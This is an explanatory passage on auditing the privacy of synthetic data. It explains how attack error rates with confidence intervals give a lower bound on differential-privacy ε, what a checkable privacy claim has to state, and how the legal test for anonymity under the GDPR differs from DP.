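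A failed attack is evidence only about how well that attack works. If it detects none of 300 similar records, its true detection rate is probably below 1%, but another attack might detect many of them. An attack can also fail because the generated data lacks the signal it relies on. Zhao and Zhang's attack performed close to guessing when the diffusion model generated images from text prompts alone. Generating images this way does not carry over the wrong labels that the attack relied on, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the model had memorised the images themselves.

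### How an audit calculates ε

To find a lower bound on ε, an auditor plays the guessing game many times on two neighbouring datasets, D with a certain record and D′ without it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the attack's detection rate on D, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its false alarm rate on D′. The guessing-game inequality then gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The TPR and FPR are estimated from a limited number of runs, so chance could make ε look too high. The auditor therefore replaces the TPR with the lower end of its confidence interval and the FPR with the upper end.

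Suppose there are 1,000 runs on each dataset, and the attack says "present" in 300 runs on D and 10 runs on D′. The raw rates give ln(0.30/0.01) ≈ 3.4. The exact 95% confidence intervals run from 27.2% to 33.0% for the TPR and from 0.5% to 1.8% for the FPR. With a negligible δ, the auditor can then say with at least 95% confidence that

ε ≥ ln(0.272/0.0183) ≈ 2.7

The auditor should choose the attack's threshold on separate runs. Otherwise, trying many thresholds and reporting the best one brings the luck back in.

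The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. Even if the attack is right every time, the confidence intervals allow for a few errors:

| Runs on each dataset | Highest ε that a perfect attack can demonstrate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |

For example, an auditor could test the release of 1,000 samples, with Laplace noise of 50 m, from the generator that memorised Alice's farmhouse. The attack would find her in about 998 of 1,000 runs, with no false alarms, and the auditor would report an ε of at least 5.6. The true ε is above 90. Anyone who mistook the lower bound of 5.6 for the true value would think the procedure offered some protection.

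Carlini and colleagues found a similar mistake in "Privacy for Free" by Dong and colleagues, which calculated an empirical ε of 2.30 from one attack and compared it with the proven ε of DP generators. Carlini and colleagues objected that 2.30 wasn't an upper bound, and that without a confidence interval it wasn't a valid lower bound either.

Averages can also hide the most exposed records. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack's true-positive rate can be only 1.22 times its false-positive rate, which corresponds to ε = 0.2, even when the attack identifies 10% of the records without any false alarms. Auditors therefore look for the most exposed record and the most revealing pair of datasets they can find.

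Training thousands of models takes a lot of computation, so many researchers attack hundreds of records in each of a few models, as Zhao and Zhang did. The results for records in the same model are not independent, which makes the confidence intervals less reliable. Even so, the rates for their more accurate DP-SGD model, 9.3% and 0.1%, suggest an ε of at least about 4.5 before allowing for chance, so using DP-SGD does not by itself mean that protection is strong.

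A proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If a proof gives ε ≤ 8 and an audit gives ε ≥ 2.7, the true value lies between 2.7 and 8. If the audit's lower bound is above 8, the proof or the software almost certainly has an error.

### What a checkable claim has to state

No result could disprove the claim "our synthetic data is private." Zhao and colleagues propose a Minimum Privacy Claim Standard for machine learning papers. Researchers who use synthetic data only to reduce exposure to real records would not have to justify that use further. Those who claim privacy would have to name the attacker and the threat, say which risks the claim does not cover, and provide at least one kind of evidence.

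Few current papers would meet this standard. Zhao and colleagues found that only a small minority of ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data combined statements about privacy with a formal guarantee or an attack. Of the seven commercial tools they reviewed, only one had an explicit ε. Some vendors cite security certificates such as ISO 27001, which cover how a company handles data but not what its synthetic data reveals.

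An audit counts as evidence under the standard, so a claim can meet the standard without any upper bound on leakage. NIST's guidelines for evaluating DP claims, SP 800-226, are more specific.

The details needed depend on the type of claim:

| Claim | What it should state |
|---|---|
| A proven DP guarantee | ε and δ; the unit of privacy and neighbouring relation; what the organisation releases; how it accounts for every use of the private data |
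| The result of an audit | The attack and the attacker's access; the target records; the number of runs; both error rates with confidence intervals |
| Legal anonymity | Who can use the data or the model; what other information they could obtain; the date of the assessment |

For the earlier run with 50,000 records, the organisation could state that it used Poisson batches and that the weights and all generated samples satisfy DP with ε = 3.14 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for adding or removing one record. An outsider with access to the code could check the batches, recalculate ε and run an audit.

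### Legal anonymity is a different test

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information, so vendors often claim that their synthetic data is anonymous. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, European regulators judge this by whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them or infer something about them, using means that are reasonably likely in practice. Regulators take into account the cost, the time and the available technology. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also asks whether a competent and motivated intruder could succeed.

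European regulators do not automatically accept synthetic data as anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted an opinion on AI models that calls for a case-by-case assessment, considering direct access to the model and current attacks. By contrast, the European Commission's research centre has described attacks on synthetic data as "virtually impossible", and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah law as an example of US legislation that treats synthetic data as non-personal if it lacks direct identifiers.

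Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that if an organisation applies DP properly, it can reduce all three risks enough for data to count as anonymous. They also argue that similarity tests are unlikely to meet the legal standard. This is their interpretation of the law, and they note that regulators and researchers have not agreed on what ε is sufficient.

A release can satisfy DP without being legally anonymous. A model with ε = 10 per trajectory gives almost no formal protection to someone with hundreds of trajectories, so an intruder might still single that person out. Conversely, an exact average over a whole country's population normally identifies nobody, but it doesn't satisfy DP because it contains no noise.

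The law also applies before any synthetic data exists, because training on personal records is itself a use of personal data. Better attacks may change a legal assessment, though they don't change a proven ε, so Ganev and De Cristofaro recommend repeating the assessment periodically.
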